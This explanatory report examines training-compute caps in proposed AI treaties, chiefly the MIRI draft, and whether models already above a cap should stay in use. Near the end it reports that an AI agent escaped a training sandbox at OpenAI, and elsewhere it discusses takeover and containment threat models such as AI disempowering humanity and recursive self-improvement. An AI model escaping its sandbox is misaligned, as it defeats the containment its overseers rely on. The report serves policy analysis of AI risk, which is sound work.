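# Training-compute caps as limits on future AI: whether models already above the cap should stay in use

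## What a training-compute cap is and why existing models exceed it

A training-compute cap forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Its supporters fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Some have made a cap central to a proposed international agreement. The cap would apply from a cut-off date onward, but by the middle of 2025 developers had trained dozens of models with more computation than the best-developed proposal would allow. Whoever drafts the agreement has to decide what happens to these models. The agreement could let them stay in use, an exemption often called grandfathering, or require a rollback, in which their owners would withdraw them.

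### Training, running and sharing a model

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article on how regulators can use such counts, likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in operations per second, is a separate quantity, like the car's speed.

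The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Each step in the exponent multiplies the amount by ten, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times as large as one of 10^22. The H100, an Nvidia AI chip that many researchers use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

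In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict an enormous body of data. A model trained on enough recipes, for example, will rate a temperature as the most likely continuation of "preheat the oven to". Post-training is the training that follows, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. A shop does post-training on a small scale when it trains a model on its old customer emails so that new replies match the house style. Leading companies use post-training for much more than style. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code, and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

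Inference means running a trained model, for example when someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter. A single request takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and over time its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A cap on training compute does not limit inference unless the agreement adds a separate rule for it.

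Where a model is stored also affects whether it can be withdrawn. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. With a hosted model, that file stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls. People who use ChatGPT in a web browser, for example, only send and receive text, and OpenAI can switch a model off for all of them at once. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file. A firm that has downloaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B can keep running it on its own server whatever OpenAI later decides, and nobody can recall every copy.

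### Why the limit falls on compute

Supporters of a cap worry about what AI systems can do. The best-developed draft of an agreement to impose one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It says that limiting training by the resulting system's capabilities would be preferable, but nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. Testers can examine a model only once it exists, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* raises the concern that this might be too late, because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain.

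Developers can calculate a training run's compute before it starts by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. A thousand H100s working at half their rated speed pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. A developer who does this calculation is unlikely to exceed a compute cap by accident, as could easily happen with a cap on capability. Outsiders can check the figure too, since large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor.

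A cap on training compute makes sense only if compute is related to capability. Researchers have found that a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, falls smoothly as training compute rises, but the link to practical abilities is looser. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real and attribute them to scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers. Either way, a FLOP count gives only a rough idea of what a model will be able to do.

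Training compute also becomes a less accurate measure of capability each year, because algorithmic progress (better methods and data) lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues put the historical rate at a factor of three a year, so a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about a ninth of that in two years. MIRI adds that more recent data point to a much faster trend. Researchers also know less about how post-training or inference compute affects performance than about how pre-training compute does.

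A model's measured training compute also depends on what is counted. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts other work meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The same model could therefore fall below a threshold under one method and above it under the other. Scher and colleagues resolve part of this problem by defining how to count an operation. Developers would have to report the higher of the raw total and its equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, so they would gain nothing by switching formats.

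Because of these weaknesses, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny. Governments have used compute thresholds in roughly this way. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, and the EU AI Act both attached duties such as reporting and evaluation to models above a certain amount of training compute, but neither prohibited training them. A cap relies far more on the same imperfect number, because it prohibits any training run that exceeds it.

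### The MIRI draft

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft in November 2025. It has fifteen articles and starts from an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries would then join. The two governments would form an Executive Council, each with a veto. Under them, a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and propose changes to the technical limits. The main rules on training are these:

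| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Training runs in the middle band would be closely supervised. Before a run, the developer would have to give the Technical Body access to the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the Technical Body could ask for saved copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour. It could also authorise exceptions, some of them above the cap, for activities such as safety evaluations,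 self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The post-training limit is aimed at existing models. Scher and colleagues define any training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, whatever its purpose. The owner of such a model could therefore keep modifying it, but with at most a tenth of the compute the draft allows for training a new one.

Enforcement depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s into declared facilities. Monitors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. Hobbyists with a few chips at home would not be monitored. Because someone could hide a large cluster, the draft also provides for intelligence gathering, whistleblower protection and short-notice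 inspections.

Chip monitoring cannot stop algorithmic progress, which at a factor of three a year would soon let a developer build a much stronger model without exceeding 10^24 FLOP. The draft therefore restricts research too. The restricted subjects listed in MIRI's *Summary* include more efficient AI chips and training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for general-purpose systems close to superintelligence. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative.

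So many existing models exceed the cap because it was set low, at 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI, a training run of that size would cost around a million dollars, which is little for the leading companies. The drafters knew that the cap was below the state of the art. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They chose a low number partly because nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence. They also expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, and by then a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025.

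Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap in mid-2025. Newer models can exceed it by far more. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has disclosed that most of its recent models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which is 100 times MIRI's cap. The agreement would let people keep using all models made before it, including those above 10^24 FLOP, because the drafters do not consider them dangerous in the relevant sense and see no feasible way to stop people using open-weight ones.

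### Proposals and law in December 2026

No training-compute cap of this kind is in force anywhere as of early December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and the American government has shown little sign of it since. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

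By contrast, some legislators want to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills to do so in both the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do and contains no FLOP figure. After the November midterm elections, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the head of the agency would decide what counts as "advanced" AI and could change the threshold over time. The agency might choose a compute threshold, but the bill is still a proposal.

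The companies have begun to discuss limits of their own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based on perplexity earlier in November. On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in response to Pachocki's article that such a limit has drawbacks of its own, one being that it takes no account of reinforcement learning.

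Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a "speed limit" on AI development and delayed pre-training the company's next model by at least six weeks. The delay was one company's voluntary decision and did not limit the size of the training run.

Not everyone who wants government limits wants a compute cap. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests several other rules for American companies. One would reserve a minimum share of each company's compute, perhaps 70 percent, for serving outside customers. Another would make companies wait some months after training a model before using it for AI research. The paper's simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute for inference. Existing models would keep running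 under both this pause and the MIRI draft, but the MIRI draft would also allow new training runs below its cap.

### The two positions

Those who favour an exemption argue that the cap is meant to prevent further jumps in capability and is not based on a judgment about models people already use. They conclude that those models can stay in use, even if nobody may train another with as much compute.

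People who favour a rollback argue that leaving the models in place makes a dangerous level of capability permanent. They add that the cap on new training loses credibility if models that exceed it remain in everyday use.

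## Stating what the cap is meant to prevent

Whether existing models can stay in use depends on why governments want a cap. A government that wants to stop anyone from training a far more capable system than today's has no obvious reason to withdraw a chatbot that people have used for a year, but it does have a reason if it thinks today's systems already do too much harm. MIRI gives the fullest reasoning for exempting existing models.

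### The argument from future scaling

Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. The level of capability at which an AI system becomes unacceptably dangerous lies above that of today's models.
2. Nobody knows how far above, or how much training compute it would take to get there.
3. If someone trains a system past that level, the damage may be irreversible.
4. Governments should therefore stop new training early and leave a wide safety margin.
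5. The margin reflects ignorance about future models. It is not a finding that the models inside it are dangerous, so those models can stay in use.

MIRI illustrates the need for a margin with a driver in fog. She knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is, so she should brake hard at once. If she stops 200 metres short of the edge, those 200 metres may still be safe, since she stopped early only because she could not see. On this view, existing models above the cap fall within that margin and may also be safe.

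Developers can forecast a larger model's loss by training several small models, measuring how the loss falls as compute rises, and extending the curve. MIRI gives two reasons why this cannot locate the cliff. Loss means little by itself, so a forecaster would have to connect it to scores on some test, and then connect those scores to what a model can do in the real world, which is notoriously difficult. The curves also hold only if algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible once an agreement had stopped most of that improvement.

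For now, any number chosen for the cap is a bet. MIRI describes its own cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, combined with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, is too little to train superintelligence. It also gambles that 10^22 FLOP, the most that anyone could use without monitoring, is too little even if someone secretly develops better algorithms.

The claim about irreversibility concerns both what a superintelligent system might do and how hard a dangerous model would be to contain. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the other catastrophes they associate with AI, such as cyberattacks or wars, but might never recover from systems capable of permanently disempowering it. Running a frontier model also takes far fewer chips than training one. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI,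 containing a catastrophically dangerous model would mean monitoring even the small clusters able to run it. It would be far easier not to train such a model in the first place.

Safety research also needs time. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage of AI development to ensure that the systems they build in the next stage will not destroy humanity. This argument supports delaying the next stage but gives no direct reason to undo the current one.

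The argument depends on the claim that the danger comes from models more advanced than today's, which can go out of date. MIRI made this claim about the frontier models of 2025. *The Closing Window* gives the same reason for allowing inference on existing systems under a cap modelled on MIRI's. Yet MIRI also wrote that frontier models might be close to some dangerous capabilities, and that AI systems could plausibly do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported in September that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI.

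An exemption would cover every model finished before the cut-off date, including models whose training had not begun when MIRI made its judgment. A drafter therefore needs to know whether the danger will still come only from models stronger than any that exist on the cut-off date, and cannot determine this from an assessment made in 2025.

### Why a larger existing model might be acceptable

Suppose a company finishes training a model with 10^26 FLOP a week before the cut-off date, and a university wants to start training one with 2 × 10^24 FLOP a week after it. Under the MIRI draft, the company could keep serving its model to millions of people, but the university could not start training, even though its model would use a fiftieth of the compute. If 10^24 FLOP is the prudent limit, the company's model seems to need a special justification.

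Supporters of an exemption can reply that MIRI would limit compute only because nobody can know a model's capabilities before training it. Once a model exists, testers can examine it directly, and everyday use provides evidence that no calculation could have supplied, so the FLOP count matters much less.

This reply is good for a model that outside testers have examined and the public has used heavily for a year or more, but poor for the company's week-old model. The draft would exempt that model too, because the exemption depends only on the date and requires no testing. Tests also have weaknesses, which MIRI says include poor agreement with real-world conditions and failure to reveal everything a model can do.

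The reply may also weaken the case for a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, at least for developers who repeat an old recipe. If a year of use shows that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is safe, that is also some evidence about the safety of a new model trained with the same compute, algorithms and data. Supporters of the cap could answer that every new run risks an unpleasant surprise, and that inspectors would struggle to confirm that a developer had changed nothing. But MIRI's plan for monitored runs already relies on inspectors checking that developers use only algorithms from before the agreement. If inspectors can do that for a run of 10^23 FLOP, it is not obvious why they could not do it for a larger one.

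Another reply is that algorithmic progress would make the cap on new models less strict in practice. If negotiations took two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of them would, at the historical rate of improvement, achieve what took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. That is more than the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Withdrawing those two models would therefore achieve little if anyone could get approval to train an equally capable replacement.

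Algorithmic progress helps to justify keeping a model from 2024, but this reply fails for a model finished just before the cut-off date. The company in the example can use the same improved algorithms as the university, and it has 50 times the compute. Waiting for the agreement does not close that gap, because better algorithms make the largest models more capable as well as the smaller ones. A long negotiation would make the exemption riskier, since the strongest models to qualify would be more capable than those MIRI had in mind.

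The fog analogy has a similar limitation. A driver who brakes stops a little beyond the point where she started braking, but MIRI's cap is set well below the training compute of the leading models. It restricts later models and leaves those already above it as they are. The leading models have not caused a catastrophe so far, which is some reassurance. But a model can gain new users, tools and tasks long after its training ends, so its developer cannot assume that its risk will stay the same.

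The fifth premise is correct that choosing a cautious limit for new models does not imply that existing ones are dangerous. An exemption still needs evidence that they are safe, which the choice of limit does not provide. MIRI's belief that current models are not dangerous could support an exemption, but that belief needs evidence from tests and experience with the models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but that is true whether or not the model is dangerous, and it is no reason to keep a hosted model running.

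### Preventing superintelligence or freezing the frontier

MIRI distinguishes two purposes a cap might serve. One is to ensure that nobody ever trains superintelligence or another unacceptably dangerous system. The other is to stop AI capabilities from advancing past the current frontier at all. Someone worried about job losses, for example, might favour the second, because even a small improvement in current models could affect many jobs.

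MIRI wants the cap to prevent superintelligence. It hopes that the unacceptable level of capability lies above the best existing models, but does not know how far above, so it recommends keeping capabilities below today's frontier as a precaution. In practice this looks much like a freeze, but preventing superintelligence and freezing capabilities have different consequences for existing models.

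If the cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, whether an existing model should stay in use depends on how close it is to the dangerous level and whether it could help someone reach that level. MIRI writes that the main goal of its threshold is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing catastrophic risk. By that standard, withdrawing a safe model would be a loss with no benefit, but the standard would count against keeping a model that turned out to be dangerous, whenever it was trained. An unconditional exemption for existing models fits this purpose badly because it would protect the dangerous ones too.

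If the cap is meant to freeze the frontier, the best model on the cut-off date sets the ceiling, and keeping it in use is consistent with the freeze. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a compute limit will not pause AI development by itself, even if it is lower than the amount developers commonly use. A true freeze would also need much stricter rules to stop improvements in data and algorithms and to prevent owners from strengthening existing models through post-training. The MIRI draft restricts research but allows post-training runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, so it falls short of a complete freeze.

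A freeze might also disappoint some of its supporters. Employers can keep finding new uses for a model that never improves, so job losses could continue for years after capabilities stopped rising. Someone mainly concerned about employment would have reason to ask for limits on how people use existing models, but neither purpose includes such limits.

Neither purpose justifies a rollback without an additional claim. A supporter of withdrawal could argue that some existing models have already reached the dangerous level, or that people can use them to build something that will. Either claim would need evidence about the particular models beyond their training compute.

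Governments could sign the same cap for different reasons and discover this only later. Finke lists several risks that signatories might have in mind, including autonomous AI, military applications, engineered pandemics and unemployment. In discussing when to relax a cap, Finke notes that signatories must agree on its purpose to decide whether the risks have fallen. They would also need to agree on its purpose to decide whether to exempt existing models. A country that fears superintelligence and a country that fears unemployment could both accept a cap of 10^24 FLOP and then disagree about whether a popular model should stay in use.

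A clear statement of purpose in the treaty would reduce that risk. The MIRI draft has one, modelled on the first article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI says it chose its compute thresholds to prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving most household and personal computing alone. Neither aim requires anyone to give up an existing model, unless that model is itself a route to superintelligence.

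### What other proposals restrict

Other proposals set their limits at different levels and restrict different activities. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Time* magazine that a pause was not enough. Later that year the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty to impose a global compute cap. PauseAI, a campaign group, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre have also made proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed many such plans and recommended a "conditional" treaty, under which development could continue if auditors found the risks acceptable.

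| Proposal | Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Training, for at least six months |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | A compute ceiling that falls over time | Training |
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | Development, deployment, transfer, possession and use |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, a number of parameters, or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's | Development and deployment, depending on evaluations |
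| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP in total, and 10^20 FLOP per second | Training and processing speed |
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | A threshold for AI safety institutes to set | Development, if audits find unacceptable risk |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | Training |

The most important distinction is whether a cap bans training or bans the models themselves. *Article IV*, a version of MIRI's training rule on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bans training. Each country agrees not to conduct training runs above the thresholds and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction conduct them. A company that finished training before the rule took effect has not broken it, and does not break it by running the model. The draft also explicitly permits continued use of existing models, which the wording of the ban already implies.

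Miotti and Wasil chose the same number but reached the opposite result. Their treaty would prohibit possessing and using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, as well as developing them, and it makes no exception for existing systems, so read literally it would require a rollback. It would also have countries prepare emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, for example by withdrawing customers' online access to it. A drafter who copied the figure of 10^24 FLOP from one text and the list of prohibited activities from the other could unintentionally determine whether dozens of models stay in use.

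The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues has no clause on models already trained. Public AI safety institutes would evaluate models above the threshold at intervals during development, and if an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. A developer whose model was finished before the treaty began would have passed all the points at which the institutes were meant to intervene. The proposed audits of security and company governance apply to developers of models above the threshold, so they might still cover that developer, but the text is unclear on this.

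Technical controls on chips can leave the same gap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs beyond a critical threshold by limiting access to hardware or controlling how it operates. Preventing training runs does not restrict models that have already been trained.

The open letter and PauseAI's proposal both used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023, as their reference point, so they are closer to a freeze than to a limit based on an estimate of where danger begins. The letter's request covered only the training of stronger systems, so OpenAI could have complied in full while still offering GPT-4. PauseAI's proposal goes further because, according to Scholefield and colleagues, it makes both development and deployment depend on evaluations for dangerous capabilities. A requirement to pass an evaluation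 before deployment would be much easier to extend to models already in use than a ban on training would be.

Yudkowsky wanted governments to lower the cap over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms, which would complicate any exemption for existing models. Suppose the cap starts at 10^25 FLOP and drops to 10^24 two years later. A model trained lawfully with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the first year would then exceed the cap for new models. A single cut-off date would not cover it, so the agreement would need a rule for existing models each time the cap fell. Yudkowsky also called for governments to shut down large clusters of AI chips, which would interrupt many hosted models whether or not a treaty exempted them.

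A higher cap leaves fewer existing models above it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, compares eight proposals and finds that only four set thresholds. Their strict limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's limit is at the top of that range. Anthropic says it used no more than a tenth of that for most of its recent models, so an exemption for existing models would cover few of them. But a higher limit leaves a smaller safety margin, because developers could continue to scale up before reaching it.

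Aguirre's limit on processing speed could also affect existing models, because running a model takes processing power just as training does. The limit of 10^20 FLOP per second is the full output of about 100,000 H100s. Depending on how a treaty measured speed, the limit could restrict the scale at which a company runs an existing model without forcing the company to withdraw it.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

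In 2026 the leading companies began to propose their own limits, mostly on how fast they build new models. Amodei's September essay set out a three-step plan: companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei stated explicitly that pacing means allowing enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

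The essay also contains an argument for keeping existing models. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thinks current models offer a great deal to study, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If this is right, a rollback that destroyed the strongest models would waste much of the time that a cap is meant to provide. But researchers can study a model in a secure laboratory without millions of customers using it, so the argument supports keeping the weights but gives little reason to keep the service running.

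*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as favouring rules that block "the training or deployment of models" past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

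Unlike a compute cap, a rule of that kind depends on whether a model has reached the capability threshold, regardless of when its training ended. If testers found that an existing model had crossed the threshold without adequate safeguards, a rule against deployment could apply to it. Legislators could still exempt older models, but they would have to explain why a capability that is unacceptable in a new model is acceptable in an old one.

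Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training its next model is narrower. The company wanted the time mainly to improve the security of its model weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably its models act as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and the delay would last longer if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects such as alignment. Customers can use Anthropic's current models as before.

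Some observers doubted that the delay would slow Anthropic much. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have finished pre-training one generation of models and be about to spend the time and compute on post-training them. The commenter gives no evidence that this happened, but the limitation is real, because a company that postpones pre-training can still improve the models it already has.

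On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits that would be "evolving". Constantin explains that they could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The position of the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal is about future systems, but an existing model could fail this test. OpenAI has not said what should happen in that case.

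OpenAI says that in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it), it paused both the training and the testing of its most capable models. The pause on testing affected models that already existed, not just future training runs. OpenAI restricted these models because of the escape and did not cite their FLOP count. This is consistent with the view that a cap should govern new training, while evidence of danger should determine whether existing models are restricted.

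The companies' plans are poor precedents for an exemption under a strict cap. When developers only slow down, each model remains the most capable for a few extra months before a successor replaces it. Under the MIRI draft, the strongest exempt models could remain more capable than any model a developer may lawfully train until the cap is lifted, and Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that could last decades. An error about the safety of a current model would therefore matter for much longer.

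Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose another way to slow development, in which companies shift compute from research that makes AI more capable to other uses, mainly serving customers. In their example, pacing reduces such research from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent and raises the share used to serve customers from about a fifth to 51 percent. The MIRI draft merely allows inference on existing models, whereas this plan relies on it to occupy chips that would otherwise help build new ones.

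To make the shift verifiable, each company would record how many hours its chips spent on each task, convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, and sort the work into categories. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic procedure could withstand determined cheating. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent.

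Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, including inference that a company runs internally to support that research, so their categories do not match the division between training and inference. They also keep a separate count of customer conversations that the company later uses for training. The same model could therefore answer a customer's question in the morning and be used for capabilities research in the afternoon, when its developer has it run experiments. An exemption based on these categories would protect particular uses of an existing model, so the developer could keep selling access to it but would not be free to use it to design a successor.

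## Measuring existing models against the cap

Nearly every leading AI model would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, while perhaps only a few would exceed 10^26. To find out which existing models an agreement has to deal with, its drafters need an estimate of each model's training compute and a rule for what counts as a single model.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers know how much compute they used, and a few publish the figure. Inflection, an American AI company, reported 10^25 FLOP when it announced its Inflection-2 model. Many companies disclose much less, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, does this in one of three ways, depending on what the developer has made public.

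Training compute is easiest to estimate when a model's size and amount of training data are known. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For GPT-4, Epoch AI based its estimate on the hardware OpenAI used and how long the training lasted.

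If a developer discloses none of this, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. Using models with known compute, it fits a curve for each test linking compute to score, then estimates how much compute would explain the other model's scores. It estimated the compute of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, this way. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, that error would have placed the model above the cap when it was actually below it.

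Errors of this size matter only when an estimate is near the cap. If an estimate is 500 times the cap, a fivefold error still leaves the model far above it. But Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so nobody outside the company can say whether it exceeds a cap of 10^26. Epoch AI also warns that the figures it labels "speculative" may be too high or too low by a factor of 30. Public estimates can show a drafter roughly how many models a cap affects, but inspectors would need the developer's own records to decide the legal status of a particular model.

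The drafter also has to decide what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts training runs that start from scratch. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by post-training DeepSeek-V3, so Epoch AI treats the two as one model. However, people use them separately and a rollback would have to remove both, so the number of products affected would be larger than Epoch AI's model count.

### Which models exceed each cap

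The table compares some well-known models with three possible caps, using Epoch AI's figures.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
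| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 7.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |

The number of models above the cap falls quickly as the cap rises. MIRI's count of 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP dates from mid-2025, and there seems to be no newer published count at that level. Around the same time, Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that were probably below it but could not be ruled out. For 10^26 FLOP, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported two publicly available models in April 2025.

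All three numbers are now out of date, and forecasters expected them to grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending mainly on investment and on how many companies train at the largest scale. Kumar and Manning forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above 10^25. Both forecasts extend past trends, so they assume that no cap comes into force.

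Counts like these are least complete for low caps. Epoch AI's projections cover only notable models, such as those that set a record on a test, attracted many citations or had many users. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, but it classed only 156 of them as notable. A cap of 10^24 FLOP could affect many obscure models that do not appear in any forecast.

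Public counts also leave out models that companies have finished but not released. Anthropic revealed three such models in December 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The newest, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. An exemption for every model trained before the cut-off date would cover these internal models too, even though the public has never used them. A drafter would have to require companies to declare the models they hold, because nobody could compile the list from public information.

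### Anthropic's disclosure

The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing by a factor of four or five each year. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its runs had been smaller than many people thought. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. backslashN noted that the figure includes post-training.

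A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not affect these models, so nobody would have to decide whether to withdraw them. But it might not restrain new models enough to prevent the jumps in capability it was meant to stop. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

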